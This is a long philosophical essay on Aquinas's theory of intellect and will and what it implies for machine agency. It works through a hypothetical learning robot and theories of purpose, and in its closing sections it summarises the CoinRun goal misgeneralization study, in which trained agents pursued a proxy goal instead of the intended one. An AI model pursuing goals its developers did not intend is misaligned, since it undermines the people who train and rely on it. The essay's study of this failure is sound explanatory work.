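# Aquinas on intellect and will, and what follows for machine agency and AI risk

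## What does Aquinas mean by saying that will follows intellect?

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar who brought Aristotle's philosophy into Christian theology. The Catholic Church made him a saint in 1323 and still treats him as one of its chief authorities. His best-known work is the *Summa Theologiae* (also printed as *Summa Theologica*), an unfinished survey of theology that the *Introduction to Saint Thomas Aquinas* dates to 1266–1272.

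Aquinas claims in that book that will follows intellect. He uses "will" to mean the power to want something because one understands it to be good. Many Catholic writers today deny that AI systems understand anything. If both he and they are right, an AI system cannot want anything in that sense, cannot choose, and cannot deserve blame. Aquinas gives reasons for these three conclusions, but he considered and rejected the further conclusion that something without understanding cannot have goals.

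### Five terms

Aquinas uses a handful of words in technical senses, and a builder putting up a house can illustrate all of them.

The *form* of a thing is what makes it the kind of thing it is, as distinct from the matter in it. A heap of bricks and timber is not a house, but the same bricks and timber in the right arrangement are. (Aquinas has natural things such as stones, fire and animals chiefly in mind, but a building shows the idea more easily.)

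*Apprehension* is the taking-in of a form by a being that knows. A builder who thinks of a house has its form in mind, but no bricks. In *Question Twenty-Three* of *De Veritate*, a collection of disputed questions on truth that he wrote before the *Summa*, Aquinas borrows an example from Aristotle to explain that a stone is not itself in the soul of someone who knows it, only its "intelligible design". The senses take in particular things, such as this damp wall, while *intellect* takes in what a thing is in general, such as what makes any house a house.

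Aquinas uses *appetite* much more broadly than we use the English word. Aquinas Online's *Appetites in General* defines it, in the broadest sense, as any tendency of a thing to an object, and gives the gravity of heavy bodies as an example. A falling brick therefore has an appetite, though it feels and knows nothing. *Will* is the kind of appetite that goes with intellect, and Aquinas also calls it rational appetite.

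### From form to will

The claim comes from Aquinas's *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), in an article on whether God has a will. The argument there is compressed, and other passages fill it in.

Aquinas's argument begins with things that know nothing. A natural thing tends towards the condition that completes it, and rests in that condition when it has it. Elsewhere he states a general rule that some inclination follows every form, and his example is fire, which by its form rises and sets other things alight. Nobody now explains fire that way, but the argument needs only the idea that what a thing is determines how it tends to behave. For example, a brick falls, bears weight and soaks up rain because it is a brick.

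Aquinas assigns both tending toward a good and resting in it to the will. A builder, for example, wants the house before it is built and takes pleasure in it once it stands. Aquinas has to include resting because he is arguing that God has a will, and he holds that God lacks nothing. So, for him, one can will something without lacking it.

Next he turns to things that know. A brick has only its own form, and so only a brick's inclinations, but a knower can also take in the forms of other things. If every form brings an inclination, a form in the mind should bring one too, in addition to the body's natural inclinations. The builder would fall from the scaffold just as the brick does, because his body is heavy, but he wants a house because he has thought of one and seen that it would be good to have.

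The claim that knowledge brings a tendency with it is probably the easiest part of the argument to resist, since the builder knows what asbestos is and doesn't want any. Aquinas answers that we know a thing under one aspect, as sensible or intelligible, and desire it under another, as suitable or good. So merely knowing what asbestos is doesn't make the builder want it, but he does want the house, because he knows it as good to live in.

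Question 22 of *De Veritate* adds that a natural tendency is directed at one fixed object, whereas an animal needs many different things, so it needs an appetite that can follow its knowledge to different objects. It also distinguishes knowing a good thing from having it, as a builder can have a complete plan for a house without having the house.

These replies show that knowledge and desire fit together well in the creatures we know, but they do not on their own show that a knower with no wants is impossible. For that, Aquinas relies on an analogy in the article on God's will. A natural thing is actually what it is through its form, and an intellect actually understands through the form it has taken in, so an intellect should have an inclination towards the good, as a natural thing does. Someone who grants that physical forms bring tendencies, but sees no reason to say the same of forms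 in a mind, can reject the analogy.

The last step distinguishes will from the desires of animals. Aquinas says that appetite is a passive power, moved by the thing apprehended. Passive powers differ in kind when the things that move them do, and what intellect apprehends differs in kind from what the senses apprehend. The builder's dog smells a particular sausage and wants it. The builder sees the house as an instance of something good, and he could see a boat or a holiday the same way.

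Aquinas considers the objection that all wanting seems to aim at particular things. A builder, for example, wants this house on this plot, not a house in general. Aquinas agrees that the will aims at individual things, but says it does so under a general description, "because it is good". As evidence, he points out that people can hate thieves as a class, including thieves they have never met, and that they want things no sense could show them, such as knowledge or virtue.

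Aquinas gives the fullest version of this step in *Question 59. The will of the angels*, in New Advent's edition. He argues that an intellect knows goodness as such, so the inclination that goes with it is towards good in general, not just one particular good. That inclination is will. In Aquinas's theology, angels are minds without bodies, and he concludes that they have wills solely because they have intellects. The reasoning doesn't depend on being human or biologically alive, so one can ask whether it applies to a machine.

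Aquinas also denies that intellect and will are the same power, except in God. The builder's intellect in a way takes the house into him, while his will is directed towards the house itself, which is outside him.

### A second route, through self-direction

*De Veritate*, Question 22, distinguishes will from animal desire somewhat differently. There Aquinas says the difference lies first in who or what determines the inclination, and only secondarily in what the creature apprehends. Something else has determined the brick's tendency. Something within the dog moves its desire, namely the sausage as the dog perceives it, but the dog cannot help craving the sausage when it sees it. The builder can incline towards the house or not, and Aquinas treats this control over his own inclination as the mark of will.

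The *Summa* distinguishes the appetites mainly by their objects, since sense and intellect present different kinds of thing. This seems compatible with *De Veritate*, where a being can determine its own inclination only if it knows the end and how the means relate to it, which only reason can know. Still, someone examining a machine would first ask whether it grasps the good in general if they followed the *Summa*, and whether it determines its own inclination if they followed *De Veritate*.

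In *Question Twenty-Three*, Aquinas uses the example of a builder to show how generality in the intellect leaves room for freedom in the will. The plan of a house in the builder's mind is general, so it does not determine whether the house will ever exist or what its accidental features will be. The builder therefore stays free to build or not, and to build in this way or that. If the form of the house were in him as a material form, the way heaviness is in a brick, it would push him in one definite direction and he would have no choice.

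### The principle runs both ways

Aquinas holds both that whatever has intellect has will and that whatever lacks intellect lacks will. Neither claim implies the other, so each needs its own support.

Edward Feser, a contemporary American Thomist, applies the argument from form to imaginary machines. The novelist Philip K. Dick described androids that were highly intelligent but had no kindness. In *Voluntarism and PSR*, Feser (2014) replies that any intelligent creature must be capable of love, in the sense of willing the good of another. He argues that will follows intellect and is by nature directed towards whatever intellect perceives as good or lovable, so an intelligent creature always loves something, even if it sometimes loves the wrong thing. By "follows", Feser means that will depends on intellect to present something as good, not that thinking ends before wanting begins. This view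 is called intellectualism.

The second claim, that things without intellect have no will, depends on the will's object. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that this object is the good and the end in general. Things without reason cannot apprehend what is general, so they cannot have a will. Instead, they have an inclination fixed on some particular good.

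Together, the two claims rule out a machine that truly understands but wants nothing. Anyone who accepts Aquinas's argument and thinks that present AI systems understand must also accept that those systems have wills. Thomists avoid this conclusion by denying that the systems understand.

### Why Thomists say that machines have no intellect

Their reason is that the concept *house* covers every possible house, while any physical object is one particular thing, such as a drawing, a model or a pattern of charge on a chip. Thomists conclude that no physical thing or process can be the grasp of a universal, so intellect must be immaterial. In *Summa Th. I-II EN Qu.9 a.5*, Aquinas likewise says that reason is not bound to a bodily organ, and that will, being in the reason, is incorporeal too. A computation is a series of changes in physical states, so on this view it does not amount to understanding,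 however long or intricate it is and however good its output. Modern Thomists extended the argument to computers, and many philosophers reject the premise about universals, the step to immateriality, or both. But whether machines understand is a separate question from what would follow if they did not, and one can take the Thomist premise as given to pursue the second.

### The chain of denials

Given that premise, anything without an intellect also has no will, so it cannot choose and is not a moral agent. A design program, for example, might produce plans for houses and keep revising each plan until the estimated cost falls below a limit.

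If the program has no intellect, it does not see a cheap house as something good, so by the argument just given it has no will.

Without a will, the design program makes no choices in Aquinas's sense. *Rational Appetite (Will)*, a page on *Aquinas Online*, quotes his view that choice is principally an act of the appetitive power, performed when appetite accepts what deliberation has recommended. The program may discard forty plans and keep one, but no will has accepted a judgement of reason.

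Without choice there is no moral agency. *Man's Ultimate End* separates human acts, which proceed from a deliberate will, from the other things people do. Aquinas's example of the second kind is a man who strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else. If the builder does this over his drawings, he is not acting as master of what he does. Aquinas identifies moral acts with human acts, so the builder can be praised or blamed, in the full sense, for deciding to save money on the foundations but not for stroking his beard. By the same reasoning, the program cannot be praised or blamed in that sense.

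Each of these steps depends on a disputable definition. Someone who uses "choice" to mean any selection among alternatives, for example, will say that the program chooses. But the argument holds if the terms are defined as Aquinas defines them.

For Aquinas, a thing can lack a will and still have goals. He holds that every agent acts for an end, because an agent that was not directed towards a particular effect would have no reason to produce that effect rather than another. In a rational being the will provides this direction, and in other things a natural inclination does. Aquinas considers the objection that the good and the end are the object of the will, and the will exists in reason, so only a rational nature acts for an end. But even if the will is for ends, it does not follow that only a will has ends. Only the will has the end in general as its object, and a thing can tend towards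 a particular end without grasping the end in general.

A thing without reason cannot, however, direct itself to an end. A man moves himself towards an end, while an arrow flies to the target because an archer has aimed it. According to *Question Twenty-Two*, nature does not direct anything to an end but is directed by something else. Aquinas therefore thinks that when a thing has an end it does not understand, some mind understands that end for it: the archer's, or, for the whole of nature, God's. If he said that the design program has a goal, he would also ask whose mind had directed it to that goal.

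The word "goal" has two senses. A program without intellect has no goals if a goal is an end that the program understands as worth having and directs itself towards. But it can still have a goal in the sense of a result that its activity steadily tends towards, such as cheaper plans.

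## What kinds of goal-seeking are possible without understanding?

Aquinas thinks that a falling stone, a plant growing towards the light, and a sheep running from a wolf all act for an end without understanding it. The differences he draws between them help in working out where an AI system might belong.

Aquinas distinguishes kinds of goal-seeking in two ways. In *The will of the angels*, he classifies things by what they know. Things without knowledge have *natural appetite*, animals that know particular good things through their senses have *sensitive appetite*, and beings with intellect have will, or *rational appetite*. In *The life of God*, he ranks things by how much of their own movement they control. A thing may control only how it carries out the movement, or also the form that prompts it, or even the end it serves. A stone and a plant both have natural appetite, since neither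 knows anything, but the plant ranks higher by the second measure because it moves itself.

Four examples come out as follows:

| | What sets the end | What the thing knows of it | What the thing controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stone falling | Its nature | Nothing | Nothing |
| A plant growing towards light | Its nature | Nothing | Carrying out the movement |
| A sheep fleeing a wolf | Its nature, through instinct | This wolf, as harmful | Carrying out the movement and, through its senses, what prompts it |
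| A person choosing a career | The person, under a last end that nature supplies | The end as an end, and how the means lead to it | The movement, what prompts it, and the nearer ends |

### Stones and plants

In *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, the question from *De Veritate*, Aquinas argues that a thing can tend towards something it knows nothing about if somebody else directs it. He is answering an objection, based on Plato, that someone who went looking for a runaway slave without knowing what the slave looked like would not recognise him on finding him. Aquinas replies that this is a problem only for a seeker who directs himself, because he has to know when he has arrived.

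Aquinas then distinguishes two ways of directing a thing. An archer drives an arrow towards a target without giving it any lasting inclination to go there, and Aquinas calls such motion violent. Whatever made a stone heavy gave it a lasting inclination to fall, so its falling is natural. The distinction doesn't depend on medieval physics, since it also separates a log that goes uphill only while somebody pushes it from an acorn that sprouts because of something inside it.

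Even so, the stone does not move itself. According to *The life of God*, its motion comes from whatever made it heavy, or from whatever removes the obstacle holding it up. A plant does carry out its own growth, but its nature fixes both the form by which it acts and the end for which it acts. A bean shoot bends towards a window because light affects how its cells grow. In Aquinas's scheme, the shoot responds to the light without sensing it, so responding to one's surroundings is not enough for sensation.

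Overcoming obstacles is not a sign of knowledge either. In *Of The Power Of Sensuality*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that fire naturally resists whatever destroys it or hinders its action.

### The sheep and the wolf

In aquinas.cc's *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished*, an article of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives a natural enemy, not because of the wolf's colour or shape. A bird likewise collects straw because it is useful for a nest rather than pleasant to look at or touch. Eyes and skin cannot detect harmfulness or usefulness, so Aquinas gives animals a further power to perceive them, which he calls the *estimative power*. Animals also have imagination, which stores what the senses have taken in, and memory, which stores the estimates. Without such a store, he argues, an animal would never look for anything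 out of sight.

Peghaire describes the behavior behind the example in *A Forgotten Sense*, a study of this part of Aquinas's psychology. A ewe flees from a wolf before it has any experience of the danger, yet it follows a dog that looks very much like a wolf. Inherited responses to smell or movement could explain this without a special power. Aquinas mainly needs the sheep to react to the wolf as something bad for it, and an inherited response might well be a way of doing that.

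The sheep controls more than the plant does, because what it sees determines when and where it runs. Aquinas thinks that the better an animal's senses are, the more of this control it has. Shellfish, which he believes have only touch, just expand and contract, and so have barely more control than plants. But no animal can set its own end. The sheep flees because nature has implanted the judgement that wolves are harmful. It did not work this out for itself, and it cannot decide to stay.

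Sensitive appetite also involves feeling. One part of it seeks what suits the animal and avoids what hurts, and another part resists whatever stands in the way. Aquinas explains that every power has a natural inclination to its own object, as sight has to seeing, but an animal desires a thing because it suits the animal as a whole.

### What a person has that a sheep lacks

Suppose a student is deciding between nursing and engineering. She can think of each as a way of living well, work out what training it would take, and give up either one if she finds good reason to. In Aquinas's terms, she knows the end as an end and sees how the means lead to it, so she can set ends for herself.

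Aquinas holds that people do not set all of their own ends. Nature supplies the last end, which is happiness, and nobody can fail to want it. In the passages that Aquinas Online collects, he says that nearer ends are open to choice so far as they lead to a further end. A student can choose to become a nurse, for example, but she never chose to want a good life. On Aquinas's view, somebody else gave us our ultimate goal, so the same fact about an AI system does not show that it has no will, although people often argue that it does. The argument has to rest on whether the system understands its goal and whether it can set and revise nearer ends in light of it.

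Aquinas holds that animals, unlike stones, act voluntarily, but only in an imperfect way. In the *Summa* article *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library), he says that an act is voluntary if it starts within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. A sheep meets both conditions up to a point. It apprehends the thing that is its end, but not *as* an end, and it does not see how its action relates to that end. It therefore moves at once, without deliberating. Aquinas calls such acts voluntary because of a likeness to will, and he adds that praise and blame belong only to perfect voluntariness.

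Aquinas is stricter about intention. In CCEL's *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals?*, he says that to intend in the proper sense is to order a movement, one's own or another's, to an end, and that this takes reason. He is answering the objection that an animal looking for food acts for an end and therefore intends it. He allows that animals intend in the sense that applies to anything moved to an end, such as an arrow shot by an archer. But a hungry animal desires the food by instinct, without the thought that its movement will get it the food.

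The comparison with the arrow seems too harsh, since a sheep perceives things and an arrow doesn't. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, argues that the choice of animal is partly to blame. A sheep that stumbles on a wolf is reacting, as most humans would, but a hunting wolf tells likely prey from animals it had better leave alone, tries to surprise its victim, and coordinates with its pack. De Haan also describes Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides over 30,000 pine seeds a year and recovers many of them over the next six months. He thinks that "instinct" is too coarse a word for all this, and that Aquinas was wrong to say that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing. It would be better to say that an animal can pursue a limited range of particular goods, all tied to its environment.

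De Haan reads Aquinas's articles on animals as describing lesser, non-rational versions of intention, choice and consent, while most readers think the articles deny that animals have any of the three. He doesn't have space to prove his reading from the texts, and the article on intention can be read the other way. But he draws the line between humans and other animals where Aquinas does. A fully voluntary agent must apprehend the end, understand it as an end, and understand how its actions lead to it, and De Haan thinks other animals do only the first.

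### A robot that learns a route

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called the reward after each action. Its designers arrange for the reward to be high when things go as they want. Over many attempts, training adjusts the program's internal settings to make the more rewarding actions more likely.

Imagine a warehouse robot with a camera. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches its charging dock and loses 0.01 for every second on the way. At first it wanders at random. After many thousands of attempts, it drives to the dock by a short route from wherever it starts and goes around a crate that blocks the aisle. The engineers then switch off the reward, and the robot still drives to the dock.

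**Natural appetite.** The trained robot is in one way more like the stone than the arrow, because nobody steers it and the settings that take it to the dock are inside it. Like the plant, it carries out its own movements. But it seems to lack a nature of its own. A stone is heavy because of what it is, while the robot is an assembly of metal, plastic and silicon that people have arranged for their own purposes. Whether any machine could have an intrinsic end is a further question. Aquinas remarks that people call running water "living" only because it looks as if it moves itself, and a Thomist can say that the robot, too, only appears to move itself.

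**Sensitive appetite.** Like the sheep, the robot is prompted to move by its surroundings, since what its camera picks up determines where it turns. Many programs of this kind also estimate, for each position, how much reward is likely to follow. A corner may get a high estimate because it is close to the dock, even though its colour and shape are ordinary. This is at least a little like the estimative power. The robot had to learn its estimates and Peghaire's ewe did not, but I don't think this difference matters much, because De Haan includes conditioning, in which rewards and punishments shape behaviour, among the things that the estimative power makes possible.

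On Aquinas's account, the robot lacks sensation. Light alters the camera's sensor, but light also warms a wall, and the wall senses nothing. In *De Veritate* he says that things which receive from others only in a material way cannot know, and that a sense organ receives what it senses in a different way, which he calls spiritual. This difference is hard to explain, and many readers will doubt that it separates an eye from a camera. Thomists use an argument about universals to deny machines an intellect, but that argument doesn't show that machines lack sensation. A sheep senses without grasping universals, and Aquinas says that its senses work through bodily organs. Concluding that a machine senses nothing therefore requires another reason, such as the machine's not being alive.

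If the robot has no sensation, it has no feeling either. Aquinas says that pleasure includes knowledge of the good that gives it, so a thing without knowledge cannot be pleased. The robot's reward, despite its name, was a number that engineers used to change its settings. It is also hard to say what would be good for the robot as a whole, as escape is good for the sheep; a full battery, for example, is useful to the people who run the warehouse.

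**Rational appetite.** The robot doesn't know the dock as an end. It may contain only settings that turn camera images into wheel movements. A more elaborate program could store a map, simulate several routes and take the shortest, which looks more like relating means to an end. But it would not consider whether reaching the dock was worthwhile, whereas the student can consider whether nursing is.

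Language models complicate this contrast because they can write at length about whether a goal is worth pursuing. De Haan treats language as necessary for practical reasoning and thinks humans are the only animals that have it. But he does not say that producing language is sufficient, and a Thomist will reply that a system can produce sentences without understanding them. The dispute is then about intellect again, and the system's behaviour alone won't settle it.

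### Where does the robot belong?

One answer is that the robot has only the natural tendencies of its materials. Copper conducts and magnets attract, and engineers have arranged such materials to produce a useful result. Aquinas's view that an instrument merely executes an action, by the power of whoever uses it, supports this answer. So does the common Thomist view that knowing belongs to living things. The Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes human knowing as the act of a living subject and denies that scaled-up pattern recognition could replicate it.

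Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on Aquinas. Enactivists, as Fourie (2026) describes them in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, tie agency to the way living things are organised. They say an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have standards that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate how it interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros, whom Fourie cites, apply these conditions to current large language models and conclude that the models are not agents.

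The problem with this answer is that the materials don't explain where the robot goes. If the engineers had made the reward at the dock negative, the same copper and silicon would have ended up avoiding the dock. A defender can reply that the engineers' aims explain the difference, just as two identical arrows fly to different targets because their archers aimed differently. That explanation seems right for arrows but is less convincing for a robot that finds a route none of the engineers had thought of.

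Tabaczek, a Thomist, allows a little more in *Virtuous AI?* (2024). He says that if appetite means an inclination to what accords with a thing's nature, possibly without any knowledge, then one could ascribe appetites to inanimate objects, including AI. The system itself, and not just the copper in it, would then have a natural appetite. But this assumes that an AI system has a nature, which the stricter view denies.

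A second answer is that the robot has something functionally like sensitive appetite. The comparison covers what the robot's states do and leaves open whether it feels anything. The robot's detours and learned estimates support this answer, as does a broader approach to agency that Fourie attributes to Floridi and Sanders, who look for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability instead of beliefs and desires. This is probably the most useful answer for predicting what a machine will do. A wolf hunts well without an intellect, and Mullins argues on Thomist grounds that non-rational AI could seriously threaten humankind.

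The second answer is weaker as an account of what the robot is. For Aquinas, fear and desire are movements of the sensitive appetite, which follows sensory knowledge. If a machine has neither the knowledge nor the feelings, a Thomist can grant every functional similarity and still say that the appetite is missing. Tabaczek discusses the common objection that computers have no emotions, and he thinks it may count against their having moral virtues in particular. Someone who holds that states with the right function are sensations and desires will reject this reply, but will also be rejecting much of Aquinas.

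The remaining possibility is that the robot belongs to a category Aquinas did not foresee. In his ranking of living things, those with higher powers also have the lower ones, so anything that can sense can also take nourishment and grow. AI systems break this pattern. The robot adjusts its route to its surroundings as an animal does, but it does not grow or feed itself as even a bean plant does, and a language model can discuss careers without ever having been hungry. Tabaczek raises a related doubt about whether categories developed for human dispositions suit artefacts.

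Still, there is less room for a new category than it seems. Aquinas's three appetites correspond to having no knowledge, knowing particular goods, and knowing goodness in general. A thing either has knowledge or does not, so a new kind of machine would not obviously need a fourth appetite. If the robot knows nothing, it belongs in the lowest category with the stone, however skillfully it drives.

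The robot may differ from the stone in how it got its inclination. Tabaczek points out that a habit, in the Thomist sense, comes from repeated action, and that a learning program might acquire a disposition in a comparable way. The robot's tendency to seek the dock came from repetition, unlike the stone's tendency to fall. But human habits perfect powers that people already have by nature, and it is unclear what power the training would have perfected in the robot.

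Training can also give a robot a lasting inclination that its makers did not intend, a failure that fits neither the arrow nor the stone. Aquinas says that when one thing directs another to an end, the second inclines to whatever the first intends. But suppose that a blue sign hung over the dock throughout training. The robot may have learned to drive to blue signs, in which case it will drive to the loading bay if somebody moves the sign there. An arrow can miss because of the wind, but the robot would go to the wrong place because of the inclination it acquired in training.

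## Does a machine have ends of its own?

A torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it. Long before anyone trained an AI system, people argued over whether a torpedo also has a purpose of its own, and their answers depended on what they thought a purpose was. The question is harder for something like the robot that learned to drive to blue signs, because nobody wanted it to go there.

An *extrinsic* end is one that a maker or user gives to a thing, as a cook gives a knife the job of slicing onions. An *intrinsic* end belongs to a thing by its own nature. In *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, Nahas (2025) finds this contrast in both Aristotle and Kant. An organism seems to act for its own growth, survival and reproduction, and a knife does not.

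### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how an essay about purpose grew out of this work. The essay helped to found *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

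Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define purpose by what a thing does, not what it is made of. They call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They think some machines fail this test. A clock fails because its movement has no final condition to reach, though it is useful to us, and a gun fails because somebody can fire it at random. But they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

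They mention the torpedo only in passing, but their account of feedback shows how one could work. Suppose that it homes in on the noise of a ship's propellers, with a microphone on each side of its nose:

1. The ship is to the left, so the left microphone picks up more noise.
2. The difference between the two signals indicates how far the torpedo is pointing away from the ship.
3. That difference turns the rudder to the left.
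4. As the torpedo comes round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens.
5. If the ship turns away, the difference reappears and the rudder moves again.

Engineers call this *negative feedback*, because the signal from the goal reduces the error. It can fail. Rosenblueth and his co-authors imagine a light-seeking machine that overshoots when its target moves, then overcorrects in wider and wider swings until it misses. They compare it to a patient with a diseased cerebellum whose hand swings further as he brings a glass of water to his mouth.

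Nothing corrects an arrow in this way after it leaves the bow. So if purpose is a matter of feedback, the torpedo has a purpose that the arrow lacks, and it keeps that purpose even if everyone who launched it has died.

The essay sets aside *final causes*, the ends for the sake of which things act. Rosenblueth and colleagues think the idea fell into discredit because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect. In the torpedo, the present error, not the future explosion, turns the rudder. Aquinas would agree about the timing, since he says that the end comes last in execution. But he also says that it comes first in intention, so it acts through a mind that already has it in view.

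In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor objected that the definitions were too loose. A perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. The definitions also relied on a "correlation" that a thing reaches with its goal, but left the term undefined, and in the ordinary sense of the word almost any two things are correlated. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a definite position relative to the wall. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, we call the ship the torpedo's goal partly because we know what torpedoes are for.

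Requiring feedback excludes the boulder but leaves other problem cases. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, discusses later philosophers who looked for two signs of goal-directedness: a system can reach its goal from many starting points, and it returns to its goal when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl shows both signs. Ernest Nagel added a condition about independent variables, and Bedau tries several versions of it. One version requires two independent restoring forces, but a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet has those. A stricter version requires the forces to be coordinated, which excludes the pendulum but also the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water.

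Bedau attributes the failures to trying to define goals without mentioning value. That seems right, at least for these examples, since a steady level of water in the blood is good for the mammal, but nothing is good for the marble.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related point in 1952. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) reconstructs his argument, which begins with a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose is the pilot's. A regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder then replaces the pilot. Jonas sees no reason why adding another mechanical part, which has no purpose of its own, should give the torpedo one. The torpedo *serves* a purpose without *having* one. It has no needs, whereas a living thing must keep drawing on its surroundings to stay alive, and so things can matter to it.

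The argument from replacing the pilot is not conclusive, since a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. The argument from need is stronger. A torpedo blows itself up when it reaches its goal and is no worse off for it. Jonas thought science could not explain need at all. Sachs disagrees, citing a newer approach in biology on which an organism has purposes because its parts maintain one another and so maintain the whole. Current AI systems don't meet that standard either, because people supply their electricity and replace their chips.

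### Goals from a program

Biologists had their own reasons to be wary of final causes. Saying that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs can suggest that the future eggs cause her to come ashore. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for goal-directedness without that suggestion. In a 1974 definition that Nahas quotes, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr said that a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". In organisms the program is genetic. Natural selection produces it over many generations, and cells carry it out as the organism develops.

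This excludes the marble, which has no program. Mayr used a separate word, *teleomatic*, for things that reach an end state only through physical laws, such as a falling stone.

Teleonomy also suits trained machines, because a program that nobody wrote can still steer behaviour. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, training adjusts millions of numbers that no engineer chooses, somewhat as natural selection changes genomes.

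But a goal could come from the current program or from the process that selected it, and these give the robot with the blue sign different goals. Its program steers it to blue signs, while training rewarded it for reaching the dock. If the program determines the robot's goal, it is pursuing that goal successfully when it drives to the loading bay, but if the selection process does, it is malfunctioning.

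Nahas objects that cybernetics and teleonomy both model organisms on artefacts, and so leave out the agent that is supposed to have the goal. In his view, we understand the purposes of artefacts through those of living agents, so we cannot use artefacts to explain the purposes of living agents. Jonas's torpedo example supports this view, since we had to mention a pilot or a navy to say what the torpedo was for.

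### The archer and the acorn

Aquinas holds that every agent has an end, even things that neither correct their course nor follow a program. By "agent" he means anything that brings something about. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, a work that defends Christian belief largely by philosophical argument, he says that it makes no difference whether the agent knows its end. The target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's motion.

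One of his arguments there (Book III, chapter 2) starts from the idea that we find fault with something only if it misses an end it was supposed to reach. If a patient doesn't recover, we may blame the doctor, but not a builder. Aquinas thinks nature can fail in this way too, as when an animal is born deformed, and concludes that nature must also act for ends.

Bedau thinks it absurd that nearly every physical process would have a goal, but Aquinas more or less accepts this. Aquinas still would not say that a marble and the bowl it rolls in together have a goal, since the marble rolls to the bottom because of its weight, which it would have without the bowl.

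In the last of his five arguments for God's existence (*Summa*, Part I, question 2, article 3), Aquinas observes that things without knowledge act always, or nearly always, in the same way, and so as to obtain the best result. He infers that they reach their ends by design and not by chance. He argues that such things need someone to direct them, as the arrow needs the archer, and concludes that an intelligent being, God, directs all natural things to their ends. Later, when he contrasts the will with natural inclination (Part I-II, question 1, article 2), he compares everything in nature that lacks reason to an instrument in God's hands.

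An acorn gets its end from elsewhere, just as an arrow does. But the acorn's tendency to become an oak, like a stone's tendency to fall, belongs to its nature, which Aquinas says it receives from God. Without that tendency, it would not be an acorn. A torpedo's end does not belong to the nature of its steel in this way, because the steel would still be steel if nobody had made it into a torpedo.

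Aristotle offered a test for this. If someone buried a wooden bed and it sprouted, a tree would come up, not another bed. The tendency to grow belongs to the wood, and the bed's shape is only an arrangement that a carpenter gave it. Aquinas calls such a shape an *accidental form*, a form that a thing can gain or lose while remaining the same kind of thing. On his account, a machine is an arrangement of this sort, so its end is extrinsic. The end of a clock, for example, is in the minds of the people who make and use it.

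Training makes the contrast less sharp. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, Aquinas says that nature is like a divine art placed inside things, as if a shipbuilder could give timber the power to form itself into a ship. He assumed that no shipbuilder can do this. Engineers who train a network come closer than a shipbuilder does, because they set up a process in which an ability develops, and a papal encyclical describes AI as more "cultivated" than "built". A Thomist can answer that a gardener cultivates roses that already have a nature, while training begins with computer chips and random numbers.

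### The agent that ran past the coin

If a machine does what its makers intended, we can easily say that its end is in their minds. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced machines that did something other than what their makers intended.

The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent (the program that plays) cannot just memorise a sequence of moves. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

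The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The reward was written correctly, but in training, running to the right and going to the coin led to the same place, so both earned the same reward.

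An agent that simply runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would collect a coin that it treated as invisible. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It says the small difference could plausibly have come just from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

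The researchers also made the wall permeable to test whether the original agent was heading for it or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

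This is a problem for the cybernetic definition. The agent uses feedback to get around each obstacle, but if it simply moves right, it has no final condition to reach. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had denied that a clock is purposeful because it lacks such a condition.

Langosco and colleagues use a statistical definition. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over the possible rewards.
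- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), the probability of the path if a fixed policy d produces it without pursuing anything, averaged over the possible policies.

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or policy. If the first probability is higher on average but the agent still earns little reward, it has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers tested this in a small grid maze. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a program that went to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random when its starting point changed.

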